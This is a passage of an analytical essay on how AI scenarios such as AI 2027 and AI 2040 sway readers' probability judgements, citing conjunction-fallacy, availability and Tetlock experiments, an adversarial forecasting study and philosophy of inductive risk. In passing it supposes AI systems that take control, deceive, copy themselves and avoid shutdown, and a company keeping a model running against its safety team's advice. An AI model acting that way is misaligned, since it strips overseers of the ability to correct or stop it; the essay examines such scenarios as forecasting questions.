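| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

(The figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.)

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are, and that the first, higher number then raises their estimate of the second. Suppose an invasion has a probability of 1% and would lead to a diplomatic break 30% of the time. The probability of both is 0.3%, but someone who has just been thinking about the 30% will probably guess too high. Readers of AI 2027 are in this position throughout, because each step is written to make the next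 one likely. A reader can agree that a committee would vote to keep the AI system Agent-4 running if a Chinese rival were two months behind, and still have little reason to expect that any committee will face such a vote.

The Poland experiment shows that at least one group of forecasters was wrong, but not which one. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Perhaps the first group gave too low a figure because they hadn't thought of Poland, and the second group sensibly gave a higher one after being reminded of a real danger.

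However, a useful reminder can't explain the mistake when the same person sees both statements. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, because it includes the first, but 58% of the students chose it. When the researchers changed the question so that a different man was over 55, only 29% made the mistake. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have misled many of the students who got the original question wrong.

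Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people overrate the probability of an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, compared with an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. Their example compares the success of a careful plan with its failure. AI 2040 shows its deal working year after year. The deal could fail because of a lost election, a court ruling or a hidden data centre. Each of these may look unlikely to a reader even if failure as a whole is not. The team gives a 48% estimate for a breakdown, which corrects this impression only for readers who find it.

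### Imagining an event without explaining it

Earlier studies had found that explaining how an event might happen makes it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested whether the explanation was necessary. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some of 97 undergraduates to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Imagining a result made the students think it was more likely. Carroll suggested that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily they can picture it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.

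If picturing an event is enough to make it seem more likely, then a scenario can persuade readers through its descriptive details as well as through its arguments. The White House briefings in AI 2027 that Gary Marcus complained about may have this effect.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported in 1982 that people who imagined themselves winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining also affected what people did in another experiment, where homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. Supporting a moratorium on AI research is a much bigger step than ordering cable television, so the effect may not be the same size. But the experiment gives some reason to think that a story can affect readers' choices without giving them new facts.

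### Tetlock's experts and the 158%

In these experiments, people either read a sentence or two or imagined a single event. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested something closer to real scenario planning and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He was interested in consultants' claim that working through many possible futures cures overconfidence.

Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. He then divided the possible outcomes into many detailed paths, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility, and asked for the probability of each. He ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' probabilities for the simple Canadian question added up to 1.0.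 Their probabilities for the detailed paths added up to 1.58 on average, although only one path could happen and the total should also have been 1.0.

Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes usually made better forecasts, but in this exercise they did worse, with probabilities that totalled 2.09 on average. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), adds that the foxes who specialised in the topic were affected most. Hedgehogs avoided much of the error by dismissing the odder possibilities. This is a problem for scenario writers, who hope to reach open-minded people who know the subject.

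Tetlock's explanation, which Caplan quotes, is that as people work through vivid and plausible plots, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Readers give each path their full attention in turn, without lowering the probability they assign to the others.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AI will cause a global crisis by 2035 and a 75% chance that it won't. She then reads three stories, each with a different first crisis: a financial crash, a war and a loss of control over AI. She finds the crash and the war each 20% likely and the loss of control 10% likely. She sees no reason to change her 75%, so her probabilities now add up to 125%.

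| Future | Before the stories | After the stories | Divided by 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crash | (not asked) | 20% | 16% |
| War | (not asked) | 20% | 16% |
| Loss of control | (not asked) | 10% | 8% |
| Any crisis | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| No crisis | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 125% | 100% |

The usual correction is to divide every number by the total, here 1.25. Her probabilities then add up to 100% again, but the chance of a crisis is now 40% instead of 25%. If she had read three cheerful stories instead, the same correction would have made her more optimistic. She could also keep her original 25% and divide it among the three crises in the same proportions, which gives 10%, 10% and 5%. This is the better correction if the stories only added detail to what she already believed. If they described a danger she had overlooked, part of the increase is justified, but she can't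 work out how much by arithmetic.

Tetlock's experts also adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1. Collins reports that the foxes' adjusted probabilities did not return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

That is a poor result for scenario planning, but it depends partly on which events Tetlock chose. The exercise raised the experts' probabilities for things that didn't happen, as Econlib notes, and any method that makes change seem more likely will score badly when things stay the same. Canada did stay together, but in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point. If slightly more of them had voted for it, some of the foxes might have looked right, although the total of 158% would still have been a mistake.

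### When several scenarios help

Consultants have some evidence for their claim too. Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar, reported in 1993 that people who worked with several scenarios widened their estimated ranges for uncertain quantities. This is usually an improvement, because people's ranges tend to be too narrow.

Suppose an official is 90% sure that unemployment in 2030 will be between 4% and 6%. She is overconfident if ranges like hers miss the true figure much more than one time in ten. She then reads one scenario with a boom and another with a slump, and widens her range to between 3% and 9%. If she had read only Citrini's memo, she might have moved to between 7% and 9%, which is just as narrow as her first range.

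A set of scenarios helps most when its readers are overconfident and it shows them futures on both sides of what they expect. A single story makes one future easier to picture and leaves the rest as vague as before. That can still be an improvement if readers had unreasonably ignored that future, as people who write alarming AI scenarios usually believe. But it takes evidence from outside the story to establish whether readers had ignored it and whether they were wrong to.

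Shardul Phadnis and colleagues found in 2015 that the content of a scenario also matters. They studied experts who judged long-range investments, and the experts tended to raise their opinion of an investment after using a scenario in which it did well. Experts who used several scenarios came to prefer more flexible investments. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but the findings also mean that whoever chooses the scenarios has some influence over which investments look good.

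Schoemaker's and Tetlock's findings can be reconciled. In both cases, stories led people to take more possibilities seriously. This helps someone whose range is too narrow, but it leads a fox who already gave the alternatives reasonable odds to overestimate them. The hedgehogs needed the exercise most, but Collins concludes that it failed to open their minds and confused the foxes.

This strengthens the case for putting probabilities on published sets of scenarios. An official who reads the British government's scenarios one at a time may find slow progress, continued progress and a take-off each fairly likely, without noticing that her probabilities add up to more than 1. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a summary of a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, proposes combining sets of scenarios with forecasts from a crowd, because policymakers can't learn from scenarios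 alone which futures are more likely. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament trained forecasters to imagine more futures, but also warned them about probabilities that add up to more than 1.

### Experiments with messages about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The experiments tested the common criticism that stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

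The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. A LessWrong post that quotes the findings is titled *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Hoes says more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

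Her caution is sensible, because an experiment on public concern doesn't test the claim that extreme scenarios narrow the policy debate. Critics who make that claim are mostly talking about policymakers, whose time is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend the same month on hiring software, even if the public can worry about both at once.

Greater concern also doesn't mean that people will act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete (2025)* tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily relate extinction to their own lives. The last of these fits the experiments by Gregory and colleagues, in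 which people imagined events happening to themselves.

If the same holds for long documents, Citrini's memo, in which a product manager ends up driving for Uber, could move more people to act than the race ending of AI 2027. A scenario's effect on policy may therefore depend little on how terrible its ending is.

### From a headline to a long scenario

AI 2027 is very different from a headline or a question about Poland. It takes hours to read and has footnotes and research supplements. In the Poland experiment, the extra detail came with no evidence, so rating the combination as more probable than the outcome alone was an error. AI 2027, however, gives arguments and data. A reader who finishes it and expects AGI sooner may have responded to METR's measurements rather than to the plot, which would be a good reason to expect it sooner.

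The sizes of these effects also don't carry over to scenarios about AI. Mentioning Poland more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, but only by adding a third of a percentage point. This doesn't imply that a vivid story would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 60%. The relative increase was smaller for the flood, where the estimates started higher. Tversky and Kahneman also say that they designed their questions to produce errors, so their results can't show how common such errors are in ordinary life.

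Extra length could make a scenario more or less convincing, because the added steps give a reader more causes that she may find convincing but also more that she may find absurd. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people made far fewer mistakes when the details clashed, as with a man who is bored by music and plays jazz as a hobby. Someone who finds the data centres in Mongolia absurd may trust the rest of AI 2040 less than she would have trusted a two-page summary.

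The early experiments do resemble ordinary reading in one way. The forecasters in Istanbul saw only one version of their question, and most people who read a scenario see only the full story, without its ending stated as a separate claim. Tversky and Kahneman think that this kind of test may give the more realistic picture of everyday reasoning, and that even experts find the error hard to avoid when they see only one version.

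They also found ways to reduce the error. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure. Asking first how many men were over 55 reduced that share to 31%. Asking how many of 100 men were in each group, instead of what percentage, reduced it to 25%. Doing both reduced it to 11%.

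Scenario writers could easily present their probabilities as counts. In a box at the start, they might write that, of 100 futures they consider possible, AI automates its own research by 2030 in 40 and later takes control in 12 of those 40. Readers could then see that the story describes a small share of those 100 futures. This might not help every reader, since similar attempts to correct people's judgements worked much less well on questions about someone's personality than on ones about numbers of men in a survey.

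A direct test would assign readers at random to the full text of AI 2027, a table with the same claims and evidence, or an article about something else. Each reader would give probabilities for a complete list of outcomes, including a plateau in AI progress, before reading, after reading and again a month later. If the story shifted these probabilities more than the table did, the difference would measure the effect of the storytelling. A fourth group could read the story with the box of 100 futures at the top, to test how much an author could reduce that effect by including the box.

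## Whether forecasts follow prior views, and what outcomes can check

Scenario writers have usually spent years among colleagues who share their worries or skepticism about AI. If those colleagues determine what they predict, good arguments from the other side should barely change their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI debate it for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

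### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had run a tournament in 2022, in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers blamed shallow contact between the groups, so the institute designed a smaller, more intensive study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

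The organisers chose eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, from people who had put the probability of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also chose eleven "concerned" participants whom they expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Most of these were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or almost no economy.

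The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They debated on a forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with an opponent in which they had to summarise the other's views. These are the median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
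| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the same reason, that politicians and the public had responded to GPT-4 better than they had feared. Meanwhile, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. (A tenth changed only to correct a typing error.)

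Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, because both groups could summarise each other's arguments. The sceptics also expected powerful AI, but they thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would be difficult, and that society would probably respond to the danger. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

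### How little the near-term questions explained

The participants and organisers also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's estimates of the risk as much as possible. They came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if a group found that AI could do this, and the concerned participants would be reassured if it found otherwise.

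Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. They give an example that shows why even a good crux does so little. A concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average, weighted by her own odds, is still 25%:

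0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

She will most likely end up slightly more worried, and only an event she thinks unlikely would change her view much. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that a single question could hardly remove most of a large disagreement, because people would already disagree less if such a question existed.

Forecasts about AI's economic effects and many of its capabilities were weak cruxes, but whether a participant's own peers would change their minds was a strong one. The researchers think the effect is more likely to arise because people would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than because they would conform. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, an article on the study, appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025.

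The study can't show that belonging to a group caused anyone's forecast. The organisers picked people because of their forecasts, so group and forecast were bound to match.

### What would count as evidence of bias

Suppose two equally careful students examine the arguments about AI. One concludes that the risk of extinction is 25% and takes a job in AI safety, and the other concludes that it is 0.1% and becomes an accountant. If others choose careers the same way, safety organisations will fill with people who have high estimates, even if none of them reasoned badly. Their shared view might also come from evidence that outsiders haven't studied. A match between someone's worldview and their forecast may therefore come from bias, but it may also come from how people choose jobs or from the evidence they have studied.

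Better data could distinguish these explanations. If people joined because of their forecasts, their estimates should already have been high before they joined and should not have jumped afterwards. If prior views distort the forecasts, people's errors on resolved questions should tend to favour their cause, and they should revise their forecasts more in response to welcome evidence than to equally strong unwelcome evidence. If the views rest on good evidence, the people who hold them should be more accurate than others on questions where that evidence matters.

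A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested also testing whether the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on every subject or only on AI. Trusting them only on AI looks more like special pleading than like a general habit of thought, which may itself be right or wrong. A second commenter replied that people who predict a catastrophe have to argue against historical precedent, so they need more theory whatever their habits are. Both points seem fair, and nobody has run the test yet.

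The closest available test of accuracy is a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 also tended to predict larger gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. However, they were about as accurate as respondents who expected slower progress, whose small advantage could easily be due to chance.

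The respondents came mostly through one organisation's newsletter and social media account, and three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. A group like this might be expected to err towards alarm, but its errors point both ways:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | 40% | 40.7% |
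| Cybench, a test of hacking skill | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for biological and similar weapons to "high" | 30% chance | It did |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents underestimated how quickly AI would become dangerous in two areas, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had an alarmist bias. The last row fits such a bias better, because people who worry about AI overestimated how much the public would share their concern. The AI 2027 team made the same mistake and called it their biggest predictive error. This is a small but specific sign that the two groups share a blind spot about society rather than technology.

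### When forecasters answer different questions

Some apparent disagreement needs no psychological explanation, because people are forecasting different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three targets: showing that AI can do something, putting it to use, and transforming society with it. Someone who expects the first in 2030 and someone who expects the third in 2070 may not disagree.

In the institute's study, for example, the concerned group's final median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. When the same people considered a wider range of severe harms over 1,000 years, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the gap was therefore about how soon harm would occur and how severe it would be, which still matters to anyone deciding what to do this decade.

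Sarma and colleagues report that survey estimates can also shift by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question about the same definition is worded. Two people who expect the same test scores can still predict AGI arriving decades apart if one of them thinks the tests are a poor guide. Epoch AI says this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take several decades.

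Clearer definitions remove only part of the disagreement. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. This counts against explaining forecasts by the forecaster's employer or community. Sarma and colleagues recommend finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values, since evidence affects each kind of disagreement differently.

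### Cautious forecasts that failed

Sceptical forecasters have also made large mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then happened, and that experts had also badly underestimated progress.

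*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports a survey the institute ran in April and May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, so sceptics do respond to evidence. But if both groups move in the same direction, the gap between them can stay as wide as before.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the leaders of AI companies slightly faster. This conclusion fits Todd's 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, although he also found that his own figures had been too low.

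If Todd is right, AI company leaders, who had the most money at stake, erred in the direction that suited them but still forecast more accurately than disinterested outsiders. Their financial interest was a good reason to expect exaggeration but a poor guide to the size of their errors, perhaps because they also see new models before anyone else.

A cautious forecast can also fail quickly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers its writer's mid-January predictions about what AI would be able to do that year. By early March, the prediction about time horizons on software tasks looked clearly too low. Another prediction was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The writer later decided that this one had failed too, but on a closer look found the result more ambiguous.

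Bold forecasts have failed too. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and rates it mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. None did, but a single miss at 60% is weak evidence about a forecaster's judgement.

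### How "What 2026 Looks Like" fared

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI. The post came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and *AI 2027 vs. Reality* credits it with predicting the boom in chatbots and the practice of having models reason step by step in writing.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo expected America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that hadn't materialised by April 2025. He predicted two of these three developments too late, which doesn't support the idea that he exaggerates the speed of events. In the third case, he overestimated harm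 to society.

This is an impressive record, but Alexander co-wrote AI 2027 and was introducing it when he praised the earlier post. People also remember the post partly because it did well. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers have little reason to look up the ones who got it wrong. A fairer test would start from a list of forecasts compiled before the results were known.

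### The grading of AI 2027

AI 2027 passes that test more easily, because people were watching it from the start. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that AI had progressed about 65% as fast as the scenario described, based only on quantitative measures. On this scale, a change that took ten months instead of five would score 50%. The team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

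| Prediction in AI 2027 | The team's later finding |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company has $18 billion in annualised revenue | About $20 billion |
| That company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| It is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0–2 months |
| China combines its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

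The authors graded their own predictions, which is a reason for caution, but they published a spreadsheet of their quantitative predictions and results. They also averaged the results by category, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. This gave a lower result than taking each prediction separately, which gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Even the coding score leaves room for judgement. The best score when the team wrote the scenario was 72%, so the 74.5% reported for Anthropic's Opus 4.1 is less than a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, put the same model's score at 80%, which would be more than three fifths of the gain. The two figures probably come from different test settings.

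The team's estimate of how much AI speeds up research is harder to interpret. One scenario author explained on Second Thoughts that the low score of 17% measures how quickly this speed-up grew, not how much of the predicted help AI gave. The score is low mostly because the team now thinks AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had predicted a rise from 1.2 to 1.4, but the true rise was from 1.0 to 1.2. The speed-up would have grown by the predicted amount, but measured from their original starting point of 1.2, it would not have grown at all.

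*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The team also stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed coding score, so the higher grade doesn't show that AI progress had sped up. There are good reasons to replace old measures with current ones, but the two grades aren't directly comparable.

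Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods of forecasting when coding would be automated gave him nearly the same date. In a footnote, the authors concede that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose the inputs, though they tried not to look at the results first. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

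### Claims that outcomes can't check yet

These grades mostly cover the technical parts of AI 2027, but two of the misses concern its political premises: the long lead that gives OpenBrain's committee its power, and China's single national project. So outcomes can test some political premises, and on these two they have supported the critics' view so far. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind held up better.

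The claims that matter most for policy have not been graded. Nobody has built Agent-4, so nobody can examine its goals, and even if a real system's behaviour could be observed, people could still dispute its motives. The committee's vote and the two endings depend on Agent-4 existing. *Situational Awareness* also makes claims that remain ungraded. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists those about automated AI researchers and The Project as open, and those about the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as pending.

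Accurate technical predictions support the endings only if people who reject the endings expected something different, and often they didn't. The joint essay by members of both camps reported no strong disagreement about the next few years, and the institute's sceptics already put a 90% chance on AI outperforming humans in most economically relevant fields by 2100. Such a sceptic could see every benchmark prediction in AI 2027 come true and still think extinction very unlikely.

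Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that most evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. When most of their own questions resolve in 2030, they will know much more about who was right in the short run. They leave open how much a forecaster's short-run record should affect trust in that person's forecast for 2100.

Forecasters could test some of a scenario's political claims much sooner. AI 2027 assumes that a company's leaders would want to keep using their best model after their safety team asked them to stop. A forecaster could give odds that this will happen at a real company by a certain date, and a leak or an official inquiry could settle the question long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

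## The philosophical argument that no scenario can be neutral

An author writing a scenario can't yet check it against what happens, so she has to decide which claims have enough evidence to include. Since at least the 1950s, some philosophers have argued that nobody can make this decision without moral values. If they are right, no scenario is fully neutral, no matter how honest its authors are or how accurate its predictions turn out to be.

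They argue against the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether a claim is true. Its defenders know that scientists have values. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel states the ideal as a demand that scientists avoid significant moral and political value judgements "as much as possible" when they make "genuinely scientific choices".

### The argument from inductive risk

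Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside some weaker arguments. Scientists choose their problems according to their values, for example, but they do so before the research starts. They also have personal biases, but these are faults that a better scientist would correct. Rudner wanted an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist:

1. Evidence never proves a scientific claim with certainty.
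2. Anyone who accepts a claim therefore has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is a moral question.
5. Accepting and rejecting claims is part of a scientist's job.
6. So scientists make moral judgements as part of their job.

Rudner compares a claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison with a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, A the harm of accepting it if it is false, and R the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim is better if

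p × R > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + R).

If passing a bad batch of buckles is as harmful as scrapping a good one, any confidence above 50% that the batch is good is enough to pass it. If passing a lethal drug is 99 times as harmful as scrapping a safe one, the threshold for confidence that the drug is safe rises to 99%. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

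The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this chance of error "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that it arises long before scientists reach their final conclusion. Toxicologists who test whether dioxins cause cancer in animals have to decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals will count as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors. A regulator who reads only the conclusion doesn't know which standard the toxicologists chose, so she can't correct for it. Readers of AI 2027 who remember only the date are in a similar position, because they don't know how much weight its forecasters gave to the accelerating curve.

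Douglas also limits how scientists may use their values. A toxicologist may not treat her wish for a ban as evidence that dioxins are harmful, but she may require less evidence before raising an alarm, because missing a cause of cancer would be terrible. Similarly, a scenario author may not move the arrival of AGI up to 2027 to frighten Congress. But she may decide that moderate evidence of deception in today's models is enough to put a deceptive AI in the plot, if she thinks omitting a real danger would be worse than including an imaginary one.

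This makes the argument less useful to critics of AI scenarios than it first appears. Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, rejects the value-free ideal because policymakers rely on science, which makes scientists more responsible for the consequences of their errors. She still thinks science can keep its integrity. If she is right, a scenario can involve moral judgements without being biased, and critics who allege bias still have to show that the author's wishes replaced evidence.

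Some choices may not involve a moral judgement at all. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) points out that a scientist could settle an arbitrary choice by rolling a die, and it is hard to say which moral view she would then be relying on. The AI 2027 team kept the year 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying, which isn't a political motive, though the choice may have had political effects.

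### Whether authors can just report probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that scientists should report how probable claims are rather than accept or reject them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. Suppose, using invented figures, that the batch is 95% likely to be safe, and that a physician needs 99% to inoculate a child but a vet needs only 90% to inoculate a pet monkey. Accepting the batch would mislead the physician, while rejecting it would deny the vet a vaccine that he could reasonably have used. The laboratory should therefore report the 95% and let each of them decide.

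AI scenarios have this problem too, since investors, officials and students choosing a career all read the same text. A pension fund may want to prepare for a 10% chance of a crash, while a student would be unwise to abandon her degree because of it.

Rudner had answered this proposal three years earlier. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has to accept the claim that the probability is 95%, and the evidence for that claim is uncertain too. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept claims about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest against his own view, and conceded that such difficulties "may be fatal" to it.

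Rudner is right that somebody has to decide when a probability is good enough to publish, but much less usually depends on it. If the true figure for the vaccine were 94%, neither the physician nor the vet would act differently. The error would matter only if it moved the figure across somebody's threshold for acting.

The dispute has continued. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* strengthens Rudner's case as it applies to people who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* defends Jeffrey's reply again, using theories about how to model rational belief.

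### Betz's defence by hedged claims

Betz thinks scientists can avoid value judgements even when they know too little to give a probability. They can report a range, say that an outcome is possible given current knowledge, or make a conditional claim ("if we assume..."). They can keep weakening a claim until it is as well established as the fact that coal burns. He wants elected institutions, not a handful of experts, to set a society's goals.

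His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors. It distinguishes six levels of understanding. The AI examples below are illustrations and don't come from the guidance:

| What scientists know | What they can report | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood | That it is poorly understood | The goals an advanced AI would have |
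| Only the direction of an effect | The direction | Whether AI tools speed up AI research |
| An order of magnitude | The order of magnitude | Growth in effective computing power over four years |
| A range | The range | China's lag behind America, in months |
| A probability | The probability | Whether AI passes a certain test next year |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution | Perhaps none |

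The AI 2027 forecasters published full probability distributions for when a superhuman coder would arrive. Betz reads the guidance as saying that experts who disagree about a probability should try to give a range of values without probabilities. The forecasters' second method gave median dates up to five years apart, depending on who supplied the inputs, so by that standard a plain range of years would have been more appropriate. But a plain range would not have given readers the estimated odds for 2027, which many of them wanted to know.

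Betz quotes Douglas's objection that scientists must still decide whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that judging an uncertainty unimportant "is always a moral judgment". He replies that some doubts are too small to affect any practical decision. People could be wrong that Africa is larger than Australia, for example, but no government needs to plan for that possibility. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims.

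Betz's strategy can always produce a safe claim, but that claim may be of little use. "AI might take control from humans by 2035" is easy to defend if "might" only means that nothing we know rules it out. But the same is true of many dangers, and a minister can't prepare for all of them. Betz accepts that the possible harm of overcautious advice deserves study, but says critics have given no detailed evidence of it.

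### What a story can hedge

An exploratory scenario is already hedged in Betz's way, because its author claims only that the events could happen. A predictive scenario is harder to hedge. In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. If that sentence and each one after it came with odds, the scenario would no longer work as a story. Jeffrey's reply therefore doesn't apply directly to predictive scenarios, but authors can get much of its benefit in other ways.

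Scenario writers can print probabilities at the branch points. If a path has ten branch points, each marked 80%, a reader can work out that the whole path has about an 11% chance. But ten branch points with two options each produce 1,024 possible paths, and a writer can tell only a few of them. Writers also treat every unmarked event as if it were certain. The obvious branch point in AI 2027 is the committee's vote, while the failure of arms-control talks takes up a few lines. Someone who thinks those talks could succeed would want a probability there too. Choosing which events get a probability is the kind of hidden decision that Douglas describes.

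Scenario writers can also state their premises, which turns the story into a conditional claim. Betz argues that a scientist who puts an assumption after "if" no longer asserts it. The AI 2027 forecasters did this by writing that their dates assume no government slows AI down. But the writer still asserts that the story would follow from the premises, and a long story can be improbable even when every premise is true. Readers tend to forget the "if", as some did with the label on Citrini's memo.

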